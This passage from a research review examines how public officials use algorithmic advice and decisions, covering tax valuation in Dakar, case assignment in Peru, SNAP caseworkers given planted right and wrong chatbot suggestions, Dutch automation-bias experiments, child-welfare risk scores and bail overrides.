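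Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that officials could value the cheapest fifth of properties while the simpler formula values the rest. The administration would first have to predict which properties those are. The researchers' prediction misses 17 per cent of them, and the formula would then overtax their owners. The split would also cost more than using the formula alone. Each franc spent would produce 463 francs of assessed tax, compared with 798 for the formula alone and 133 for officials alone.

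### Assigning cases at Peru's environmental agency

Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, tested an algorithm that assigned cases to its legal analysts, a task managers normally do. The analysts draft charges against firms, assess the firms' responses and propose fines. An unresolved case expires nine months after the agency notifies the firm of the charges, or twelve months with an extension. In 2023 OEFA had a large backlog and hired dozens of temporary analysts to reduce it.

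The algorithm first divided each sector's cases at random among that sector's analysts, as evenly as possible. It then calculated which cases each analyst had time to finish and scheduled them, with the most urgent first. It repeated this process 100 times, and OEFA used the version in which the most cases were due to be finished by the end of the year. The calculation accounted for each case's complexity but not for each analyst's skill or experience.

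Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. In the final sample, 56 randomly chosen analysts received the algorithm's lists, while managers assigned cases to the other 39. The algorithm first made lists for everyone. OEFA then erased the second group's lists and asked managers to redistribute the same cases, so that neither group started with an easier set. For a random selection of cases, analysts also saw suggested completion dates, which they could ignore.

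By the end of 2023, analysts had finished 44 per cent of the cases in the managers' group, 38 per cent of those in the algorithm's group, and 40 per cent overall. After adjusting for differences between analysts and cases, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that automated assignment lowered the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Suggested dates raised it by about 4 points.

Both estimates are statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and only with the adjustments. When the researchers reshuffled the assignments 1,000 times to see what chance alone would produce, about 7 per cent of the results were at least as large as the 5-point drop. OEFA had also cancelled seven lists from the managers' group and two from the algorithm's before the trial began, though the remaining groups looked similar on the characteristics the researchers could check. Managers had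 fewer analysts than usual to assign work to, which may have helped them by letting them consider each one more carefully.

The researchers' main explanation is that managers matched complex cases to experienced analysts. In the managers' group, cases on experienced analysts' lists were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than those on other analysts' lists. In the algorithm's group, the difference was only 3 points. The algorithm's shortfall was also concentrated in complex cases, although this pattern is weak and is not statistically significant in one version of the analysis. OEFA had hoped that more equal workloads would help, but the algorithm did no better in teams where caseloads were less equal.

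Managers considered analysts' years of experience, which OEFA's records included. An algorithm could have used this information too, at least for existing staff, but the agency had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when it ran the calculation. Managers also had soft information that the records lacked about who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure.

Suggested dates seemed to help mainly when managers had assigned the cases. In that group, a case with a date was about 6 percentage points more likely to finish on time than one without. Dates made almost no difference for analysts who worked from the algorithm's lists. However, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Analysts may also have finished dated cases first at the expense of their other work. In the managers' group, analysts with a larger share of dated cases did finish more cases overall, but managers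 had chosen who received the dated cases.

Ferreira and Cermeño León found no clear effect of either change on fines or appeals. They could measure these only for cases that had progressed far enough, so the comparison could miss some effects on quality.

### Why the results differ

Four conditions help explain why the formula did well in Dakar while the algorithms did worse elsewhere: whether the algorithm had ground truth to learn from, how much expertise officials had, whether officials held useful soft information, and whether they carried out what the algorithm chose.

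| | Senegal tax audits | Dakar property values | Peru case assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth for calibration | None before the audit | 4,916 expert valuations | None on which analyst suited which case |
| Officials' expertise | High | Low, especially on expensive property | Managers knew their analysts |
| Soft information | Probably useful | Useful mainly on cheap property | Analysts' writing and reliability |
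| Carrying out the output | Inspectors did fewer of the algorithm's audits | The formula set values without further work by officials | Analysts started the algorithm's cases as promptly as managers' cases |
| Who did better | Inspectors | Formula | Managers, by an uncertain margin |

The three trials cannot show how much each condition matters, because several conditions differed at once. Dakar's formula had good training data, but the officials involved were also inexperienced and could not ignore its output. Inspectors at Senegal's tax authority might still not have carried out the audits chosen by the audit score, even if it had been given equally good data.

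The Dakar trial offers some separate evidence on ground truth, because Knebelmann and colleagues refitted their formulas to values that owners and tenants had given in surveys. These values were much less reliable than the assessors', and the new formulas explained only 33 to 58 per cent of the variation in the survey values. The formulas still appeared more accurate than officials, but only the difference in median error was statistically significant, and they no longer shared the tax more fairly between cheap and expensive property. A formula fitted to poor data may therefore still outperform weak officials but lose much of its advantage.

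### Questions for a designer

An agency can investigate each condition before it chooses a design:

- Can it find the right answer for a representative sample of cases? The assessors in Dakar valued about 6 per cent of the properties in the study area. A tax authority can audit some firms at random, as Pakistan did in the years that Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, used to estimate what audits achieve. Without such a sample, the agency cannot tell how often the algorithm is right, which is a strong reason not to let its output stand.

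- How well do officials do on cases where the answer is known? The photograph exercise in Dakar was a simple way to find out. The agency should break the results down by type of case and by official, since an average can hide large differences. It should also test whether training helps before counting on it. A fact sheet about property values did not make Dakar's officials more accurate, and the researchers had to exclude the worst 39 per cent of officials before the rest were no longer significantly less accurate than the detailed formula.

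- Do officials know something useful that the algorithm lacks? The agency can record officials' judgements before they see the output, add these to the model and check whether its predictions improve. In Dakar, adding officials' valuations raised the share of predictions within 30 per cent of the assessors' value from 58 to 63 per cent. A larger gain would strengthen the case for override. If the useful knowledge is something simple, such as an analyst's years of experience, the agency can give it to the algorithm instead.

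- Who has to act before the output takes effect? A formula's valuation can go straight onto a tax bill, but an audit needs an inspector's time. Where officials do the work, the agency should compare completion rates for the cases that they chose and those that the algorithm chose. A large gap would mean that a design the agency regards as allocative is partly advisory in practice.

Within one programme, a formula may do better than officials on some types of case and worse on others. An agency could let the formula decide the types where officials do poorly and keep officials in charge where they have better information, if it can tell the two apart in advance.

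### Comparing advice with decision directly

None of the three trials randomly assigned the same algorithm to advise in some cases and decide in others. Dakar's officials never saw the formula's values, so the trial cannot show whether officials would have improved them or made them worse. In Peru, the dates for finishing a case were only suggestions, while automated assignment decided who would handle it. The 4-point gain and the 5-point loss therefore come from different tasks as well as different degrees of control.

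Judges made every decision in the bail trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, and the trial varied whether they saw an algorithm's advice. Ferreira and Cermeño León say researchers still need to test designs in which an algorithm recommends an assignment and a manager can override it.

An agency could test this directly by randomly dividing its teams into three groups. In the first, managers would assign cases unaided. In the second, managers would see the algorithm's list and could change it. In the third, the list would go straight to analysts. Comparing the second group with the third would show whether override improves on the algorithm, and comparing the second with the first would show whether advice improves on managers alone.

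The trial would have to be large. Judging by the margin of uncertainty in the Peru trial, which had 95 analysts, a similar trial would reliably detect only effects of about 7 percentage points or more. To detect an effect half that size, an agency would need roughly four times as many analysts for each comparison.

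## Experiments that give officials right and wrong advice

Even a trial like this would not show how often managers corrected the algorithm's errors, because real cases rarely come with a known right answer. Researchers can instead write test cases, settle the answers in advance and choose what advice each person sees. Responses to wrong advice give the correction rate, *c*, and responses to right advice give the false override rate, *d*. A group without advice shows what people already knew, which helps to distinguish errors caused by ignorance from those caused by following the advice.

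### Testing caseworkers on food-assistance rules

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Its rules are complicated, and many applicants ask caseworkers at nonprofit organisations for help. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's suggestions make these caseworkers more accurate.

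The experiment included 125 caseworkers with about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California. The topics came from mistakes that state agencies had made in real cases, and at least two experts in checking SNAP decisions confirmed the correct answer to each question. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which is allowed for older clients but not for those who are under 60 and not disabled.

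Thirty-one randomly chosen caseworkers worked without suggestions, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had generated the suggestions beforehand with large language models, though the chatbot appeared to be live. With the experts' help, they chose the most helpful right suggestion for each question and, for 35 questions, the most plausible wrong one. They varied the mix of right and wrong suggestions to set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53 and 100 per cent.

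These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims, so a false override cannot deny anyone a benefit. It could, however, persuade an eligible person not to apply, and that person would then have no refusal to appeal.

Caseworkers without suggestions got 49 per cent of the questions right, where guessing would have given 20 to 25 per cent. Suggestions helped at every level of quality, but caseworkers fell further behind the chatbot as it improved:

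| Range of chatbot accuracy | Score from following every suggestion | Caseworkers' actual score | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–73% | 63.1% | 57.1% | 6.0 |
| 80–93% | 86.7% | 73.2% | 13.5 |
| 96–100% | 97.9% | 76.3% | 21.6 |

### Wrong advice does most damage on easy questions

To compare right and wrong suggestions fairly, Gosciak and colleagues looked only at the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The last column below is calculated from their results and shows how accurate a chatbot must be before caseworkers do better with it than without it.

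| Questions | Right after wrong advice | Right without advice | Right after right advice | Chatbot accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 29.7% | 75.0% | 85.4% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% | 17% |
| All 35 | 18.5% | 38.0% | 72.9% | 36% |

On easy questions, wrong advice cut caseworkers' accuracy from 75 to 30 per cent, a fall of 60 per cent (Gosciak and colleagues say about two-thirds). Most caseworkers would have known these answers without advice, so the fall is good evidence of over-reliance. On hard questions, caseworkers without advice did no better than guessing, so wrong advice could rarely have overridden what they knew.

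The result for easy questions rests on only four questions. The researchers also sorted questions by how well the group without advice had done on them, which exaggerates the contrast, since some questions will look easy only because that group happened to do well. But results were in the same direction on three other questions, which every caseworker answered and whose difficulty experts had rated in advance. Across these three, accuracy was 58 per cent without advice, 82 per cent with right advice and 25 per cent with wrong advice.

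Whether an advisory chatbot is worth using therefore depends on what officials will ask it. A chatbot that is right 75 per cent of the time would greatly improve answers to hard questions but, on these figures, make answers to easy ones worse. The losses on easy questions may not show in overall accuracy, because the gains on hard ones may outweigh them.

Caseworkers also struggled when the right answer depended on the client's circumstances, as in the question about medical travel. On these four questions, they were right 33 per cent of the time without advice, 68 per cent with right advice and only 7 per cent with wrong advice. Agencies often keep a person in the process to notice such details.

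### The underreliance plateau

Gosciak and colleagues use the term "AI underreliance plateau" for the way caseworkers' scores level off as the chatbot improves. The plateau is clearest on hard questions. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always correct still got only 65 per cent of these right, compared with 22 per cent for those without one. Every wrong answer given with that chatbot was therefore a false override, so *d* is 0.35, even though the caseworkers would have done little better than guess on their own.

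Across all the questions, caseworkers were right 78.7 per cent of the time after a right suggestion and 18.5 per cent of the time after a wrong one. That gives a *d* of 0.213 and a *c* of 0.185, so they were slightly more likely to answer wrongly after a right suggestion than to correct a wrong one. At these rates, override could improve accuracy only if the chatbot were wrong more often than right. The comparison is slightly unfair to the caseworkers, because wrong suggestions came with harder questions than average, and a caseworker who rejected one still had to choose among three or four other options.

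These two rates can account for most of the plateau. If *c* and *d* stay the same however accurate the chatbot is, the formula for final accuracy predicts scores of 56, 71 and 77 per cent in the three ranges of chatbot accuracy. The actual scores were 57, 73 and 76 per cent. There may therefore be no point at which better advice stops helping. Caseworkers reject about a fifth of right suggestions throughout, so the number of right suggestions they reject grows as the chatbot improves. Each extra percentage point of chatbot accuracy raised caseworkers' scores by about 0.6 points on average.

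Between the middle and top ranges, the chatbot's accuracy rose by 11 points, but the caseworkers' accuracy rose by only 3. An agency that pays for a more accurate model could therefore lose much of the benefit.

### Why caseworkers rejected right suggestions

Gosciak and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of trust. On average, caseworkers thought that 76 per cent of the suggestions were right and said they had followed 70 per cent, but 86 per cent were right. Raising trust in all suggestions, however, would also lead people to accept more wrong ones. A more serious problem is that caseworkers could not tell good advice from bad. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match).

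Caseworkers' agreement with suggestions seems to have depended more on habit than on the chatbot's quality. Those who had often agreed with earlier suggestions tended to agree with later ones, and agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Years of experience made little difference to scores. Caseworkers took about as long with suggestions as without them, with medians of about 37 and 38 seconds per question.

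Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing the exact policy text behind each suggestion. Nava, the company whose chatbot for caseworkers inspired the experiment, includes these quotations in its answers, but the experiment left them out. Caseworkers who can read the rule can check the advice against it, which could both raise *c* and lower *d*. A general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes doesn't help them check the advice, and could make them reject right suggestions as well as wrong ones. The researchers are now testing whether quotations improve accuracy.

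### Better than people alone, worse than the algorithm

The caseworkers' results fit a wider pattern. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of earlier studies of how people and AI perform together. According to Gosciak and colleagues' summary, people and AI working together tend to do worse than the better of the two working alone.

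A combination can fail this demanding standard and still help people. Caseworkers with the best chatbots scored 27 points higher than those without one, but 22 points lower than they would have by following every suggestion. Results also vary between tasks, as they did in the medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, so an office cannot base its choice on a pooled average alone.

### Comparing an algorithm's advice with a consultant's

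The food-assistance experiment did not test whether caseworkers would have treated a human adviser differently. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that changed only the stated source of the advice.

Participants imagined sitting on the board of a secondary school. The school had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. A random half read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Both groups were told that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

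The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, always had a positive or mixed evaluation, while a colleague with a higher score had the negative one. The scenario drew on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite her good reputation.

The first two experiments, in early 2020, used members of the public, who can serve on Dutch school boards as volunteers. The third, in February 2021, used civil servants from national and local government, including defence and the police. If participants had automation bias, more of them would reject the lowest-scoring teacher when they believed the score came from an algorithm.

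| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

None of the experiments found automation bias. In the two experiments with members of the public, the differences were small enough to be chance. Even combined, these two experiments could reliably detect only a difference of about 5 percentage points or more, so they do not rule out a small bias. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants.

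No teacher in these experiments was the right one to let go, so the experiments measure which evidence people prefer, not whether they choose well. If the score really was 95 per cent accurate, the large majority who followed a brief written comment instead may have rejected good advice.

Caseworkers in the food-assistance experiment often accepted wrong advice, while the Dutch participants usually rejected a score that conflicted with other evidence. This is possibly because the Dutch participants had the conflicting evidence in front of them, whereas the caseworkers had to rely on memory, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. An agency could easily test whether officials catch more errors when the evidence appears on the same screen as the output.

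### Selective adherence

People may also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which is known as selective adherence. To test for it, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc changed the name of the lowest-scoring teacher in their second and third experiments. A random half of participants saw a typical Dutch surname, and the other half saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent. The figures show how many rejected the lowest-scoring teacher:

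| Participants and source of score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Public, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Public, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources, 12.3 per cent of the public rejected the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 8.6 per cent rejected the one with the Dutch surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat this as evidence of selective adherence. The difference is statistically significant on a test that counts only differences in the direction they had predicted (p = 0.042), but not on the more usual test, which counts differences in either direction (p = 0.083). It also loses significance among participants who showed that they had read the task properly, though that group is smaller.

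Most of the difference came from the consultants' scores. When the score came from an algorithm, the gap was only 1 point. The contrast between the two sources could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that people are less selective with algorithms, but it offers very little direct evidence that they are selective with algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected an algorithm to make the bias worse by giving people a neutral-looking excuse for prejudice, but they found no sign of that.

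The design also cannot separate selective adherence from ordinary discrimination. Only the lowest-scoring teacher's name changed, so participants who were more willing to dismiss someone called El Amrani, whatever her score, would have produced the same result. The two problems need different remedies, because correcting how people use the score would not stop them from discriminating without it.

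Some other experiments do suggest that people follow algorithms selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Participants followed an algorithm's risk score more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

### Why civil servants showed the opposite pattern

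Among civil servants, 5.0 per cent rejected the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 8.3 per cent rejected the one with the Dutch surname, a statistically significant difference on the usual test. The civil servants took part weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

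Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most plausible explanation is that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They also consider that participants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially since a government-owned research programme had invited them. They doubt that professional training made participants less biased than the public, because other studies have found discrimination among trained officials.

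Some evidence supports the idea that the scandal affected trust in algorithms. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be chance. But a real difference could have gone undetected in this smaller group, and the comparison does not test the effect of the teacher's name. No civil servants took the test before the scandal, so the experiments cannot separate the scandal's effect from the effect of being a civil servant. They also cannot show whether any greater alertness lasted.

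The result therefore does not prove that officials are free of selective adherence. An agency would need to test its own staff, preferably by comparing real decisions, where people have less reason to give the answer that looks best.

### How real work differs from a survey

Survey tasks remove much of what shapes decisions in an office, including the chance to look things up. Gosciak and colleagues asked caseworkers not to use other tools. In their normal work, 63 per cent search Google and 46 per cent seek an answer in person at least once a day. Checking a rule or asking a colleague should help officials correct errors and accept right advice, so the experiment may understate how well they tell right advice from wrong.

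But checking takes time, and an official with a long queue may skip it. This would probably lower both *c* and *d*, since either kind of override takes effort. If officials spoil more right outputs than they correct wrong ones, a heavier workload could improve overall accuracy while letting more of the algorithm's errors through. Gosciak and colleagues found that 37 per cent of the caseworkers failed a check of whether they were reading carefully, but kept them in the main results because they thought this reflected real working conditions.

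The mix of cases also affects how much a chatbot helps. Caseworkers said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work, and the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult ones. If everyday questions are easier, a chatbot has less to add and its mistakes do more harm. It may also make more mistakes in daily work, where caseworkers are more likely to ask open-ended questions. Nava's chatbot answered 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76 per cent when the same questions were open-ended.

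Nobody lost a job or a benefit because of an answer in these experiments, and no participant had to defend a decision to a manager. Officials who must explain a decision may examine the advice more carefully, or they may follow it because an algorithm's error is easier to excuse than their own. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc discuss a "moral buffer", in which people feel less responsible when a machine seems to be in charge, but a survey with no consequences is a poor test of this. Participants also decided alone, whereas a real school board would discuss the teachers, and a member who had seen one of them teach might persuade the others that her score was wrong.

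Each Dutch participant made only one decision, so nobody could learn how reliable the score was. Earlier research did find automation bias in aviation and healthcare, where people routinely use dependable automated systems. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore warn that officials may defer more as they gain experience with algorithms that work well, and call for experiments in which people use the same system repeatedly.

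Feedback may not be enough to teach people when to follow advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a 2019 study by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi in which an algorithm's predictions did not significantly change people's predictions of reoffending, even when people learned how accurate the algorithm was or had an incentive to be right. Officials may also hear about their mistaken refusals but never learn of many mistaken grants, because a person wrongly refused a benefit may appeal, while someone wrongly granted one has little reason to report it.

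## What officials do with scores in live cases

Case records and recordings of meetings show how officials treat an algorithm's output when the consequences are real. But live cases have no answers settled in advance, so it is harder to tell which outputs were wrong. Many outputs are also scores rather than recommendations, and a 35 per cent risk score isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect evidence, such as what caseworkers say to each other, how they react when a technical fault distorts a score, and what happens to people whom judges release.

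Most of this research concerns child protection in the United States. Agencies there receive reports of suspected abuse or neglect and must decide which ones to investigate. A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or put a family through an intrusive and unnecessary investigation.

### What caseworkers say about a score

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. As part of a randomised trial, the county showed some teams a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. The model used 460 pieces of information, mostly about a family's past contact with child welfare and public benefits, but not the contents of the new report. A score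 below 9 meant a risk of less than 5 per cent, and a score of 20 meant a risk of 35 per cent.

The county told teams to discuss each report first and then consider the score in their final decision. When the score matched their view, teams said something like "sounds about right" and moved on. The researchers never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team.

Teams mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range because they had to make a yes-or-no decision and these scores did not clearly support either answer. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another said such scores were useless. The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal at every score, so a team could have set a level of risk above which it would investigate, but none of the teams discussed these percentages.

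Caseworkers paid more attention to extreme scores, but when one conflicted with the team's view, they usually looked for reasons the tool was wrong. One team closed a report that had scored 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. In other cases, caseworkers said the tool gave too much weight to alcohol, or that its data did not show that a family was already seeing a social worker.

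Some of these explanations were sound. The model did not use the new report, so a caseworker who read in it that a child had just been injured had good reason to investigate whatever the score. Other explanations rested on mistakes about the tool. For example, caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model did not use those records. The county had given everyone three hours of training, but some caseworkers admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know which records the model used, which would make it hard to judge what a score had missed.

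Eiermann and colleagues found no statistically significant link between scores and decisions, and only two cases in which a score changed a team's mind. In both cases, a high score (16 and 20) led caseworkers to reconsider a report they had planned to close. In the second, which involved alleged sexual abuse, the caseworkers alerted colleagues who were already reviewing another report about the same child.

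The teams were not necessarily wrong to ignore the tool. Even at a score of 20, about two-thirds of children stay at home, so closing a report that scored 19 may well be the right decision. The tool was also new, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

Two trials suggest that high scores can still change decisions. Eiermann and colleagues found that in Douglas County's wider trial, caseworkers with access to scores investigated high-risk cases slightly more often but treated low-risk cases much as before. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, 2026) found a similar pattern in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual case records. The 14-month trial covered 4,752 referrals of children. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for children at the highest predicted risk but changed little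 for the rest. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, which suggests that supervisors were right to act on the high scores.

Risk scores may have little effect on an agency's overall results. Eiermann (2024) studied 121 counties in eight states and found that using risk scores during investigations reduced the share of investigated children with confirmed maltreatment by about 1 per cent, mainly among children at relatively low risk.

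### A fault that showed workers the wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a similar score for its child-welfare hotline in August 2016. The tool estimates the risk that a child will be placed outside the home and the risk that someone will report the child again, each on a scale from 1 to 20. The call worker sees the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool also shows a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

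For a time, a fault made database queries return zeros for some of the information about families, so the tool displayed some scores that were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated from corrected data. Most were right or nearly right, but the rest created a natural experiment, which let researchers compare cases much as they would in a trial. An actual trial would have been unethical because it would have meant deliberately showing workers wrong scores for real children.

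If workers had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not the score was right. In fact, they treated them very differently, as the figures for displayed scores of 11 to 15 show:

| Displayed score | Share investigated | Share of investigations that led to services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
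| Right or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Unlike the faulty calculation, workers had the caller's account and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who start with the tool in place would do as well.

The screen did not list the information behind each score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that such a list might have exposed the fault, since a worker could have noticed an incorrect zero. But workers might also have trusted the list and stopped checking the original records.

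The result has two limits. First, the recalculated score is only what the algorithm would have displayed without the fault, and the algorithm can be wrong about a family even with correct data. Second, the later decisions to offer services, which are better evidence that workers had chosen the right cases, exist only for families that the agency investigated.

Second, the fault did not affect cases at random. In a new analysis under the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) compared cases with the same recalculated score. The odds that workers would investigate were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. A low score is unlikely to have encouraged workers to investigate, so these cases were probably more worrying in ways that neither the displayed nor the recalculated score captured. Some of the difference in the table may therefore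 reflect what callers said rather than workers' skill at spotting a wrong score.

### When a flag made departure harder

Workers were less successful when the fault produced a mandatory flag by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated 57 per cent of cases with a mistaken flag, compared with 66 per cent of all flagged cases, so they could tell some of the mistaken flags from the others.

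Fogliato and colleagues estimate that a mistaken flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation compared with similar unflagged cases, and that these investigations were less likely to lead to services. Both estimates are imprecise, and neither meets the strict standard of significance the researchers set. They describe the result as a slight tendency towards automation bias.

The tool also changed which families the county investigated. Before the tool, workers had barely distinguished between cases that met the test for a flag and those that did not. Afterwards, they investigated 77 per cent of cases that met the test, up from 65 per cent, and 49 per cent of other cases, down from 61 per cent. The share of investigations that led to services rose from 14 to 17 per cent. Other changes at the agency could have contributed to this, because the study compared two periods without a control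 group. However, the researchers found no similar shift between two earlier periods.

### Racial disparities in Allegheny County

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with the hotline's workers and four years of its decisions. The paper calculates that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 per cent if the algorithm had decided alone, compared with 9 per cent when workers decided. Workers said they considered the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations.

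Fogliato and colleagues also found smaller disparities under the workers' decisions than under the algorithm alone. Workers prevented the algorithm from widening the existing gap, but disparities did not change significantly after the tool was introduced.

A smaller racial gap in investigations doesn't by itself show that the decisions were better. Workers may have corrected errors by declining to investigate Black families whose risk the algorithm had overstated because of past contact with the authorities, but they may also have made new errors by missing children who were in danger. To find out, the county would need to know what happened to the children whose cases it closed. The comparison also depends on a hypothetical rule for turning scores into investigations, since the algorithm never decided alone.

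### Judging bail overrides when some outcomes are missing

The same problem is more severe in bail decisions. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime if released. Comparing only released defendants would be misleading, because judges choose whom to release.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, whose study of 62 judges provided the earlier override figures, relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, and the lenient ones release some people whom the strict ones would detain. By comparing outcomes across judges, the researchers estimated how often defendants with a given risk score would offend or miss court if judges released all of them. They then used these estimates to calculate how the algorithm would have performed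 at each judge's own release rate.

The method depends on extrapolation because no judge releases everyone. The estimates are least certain for the kinds of defendants that even lenient judges usually detain.

The 10 per cent of judges who beat the algorithm on this measure probably did so by using soft information. Most of the others did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Both groups worked in the same court system with the same tool, so the difference came from how individual judges used their discretion.

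Uneven use of a tool can also add to inequality. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a 2019 study of bail in Kentucky by Alex Albright, who found that the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. This resembles the selective adherence found in some experiments, although researchers using court records can't rule out that other differences between the cases explain the pattern.

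Errors similar to Allegheny's occurred in Maryland, where people sometimes made mistakes when working out recommended sentences. Shawn Bushway and colleagues examined such cases in a 2012 study of sentencing records. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of the study, judges tended to follow recommendations for violent offences that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high.

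Allegheny's workers showed the opposite tendency. They often investigated when a score was too low, but outside the highest range they barely distinguished correct scores from ones that were too high. Officials in both places seem to have been better at catching errors that ran against their inclination, which was towards leniency in Maryland and caution in Allegheny. An agency that measures only an average correction rate would miss this pattern.

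### Employment services

In a trial that Stefanie Behncke, Markus Frölich and Michael Lechner reported in 2009, Swiss employment offices tested a system that predicted how each available programme would affect a client's job prospects and suggested the best one. A random half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices received the predictions. They were still free to choose the programme themselves, and they largely ignored the system. The researchers concluded that caseworkers would need stronger incentives to use it.

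Poland introduced a system in 2014 that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Counsellors could change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. It attributed this to counsellors' lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and belief that the computer was objective.

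If 10 per cent of the Polish profiles were wrong, counsellors corrected fewer than 10 per cent of those errors, even if every change they made was right. The Polish figure does not show how many profiles were actually wrong.

If the official did nothing, the Swiss system's suggestion had no effect, whereas the Polish system's profile stood. Officials in both countries mostly took the course that required less effort, though other differences between the systems may have mattered too. The Polish system was therefore allocative in practice, even though counsellors could reject any result.

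In Colorado, officials called adjudicators decide who qualifies for unemployment benefit. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the adjudicator sends them questions. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a language model that drafts these questions. Eight adjudicators worked through past claims, using the model in some weeks but not in others.

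The adjudicators used the model's draft unchanged 22 per cent of the time and discarded it entirely 1 per cent. In blind comparisons, the agency's quality reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the model's originals. But the edited drafts were no better on average than questions adjudicators wrote without the model, and they took about as long to produce. All eight adjudicators nevertheless said the tool was useful.

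Magesh and colleagues see little evidence of over-reliance or disregard in these results, but their trial was not a strong test of either. They did not plant errors in the drafts, so the drafts the adjudicators left unchanged may have been good or may have contained mistakes they missed. The adjudicators were also writing questions about old claims rather than deciding live ones.

### What makes officials follow or reject a score

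Allegheny's experience suggests that access to other evidence matters a great deal. Workers could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, neither of which depended on the faulty calculation. The order in which officials see the evidence may also matter. Douglas County's teams formed a view before they saw the score, which protected them from simply following it but may also have led them to defend a decision they had already reached. Fogliato and colleagues note that experiments in which people decide before seeing advice have had mixed results.

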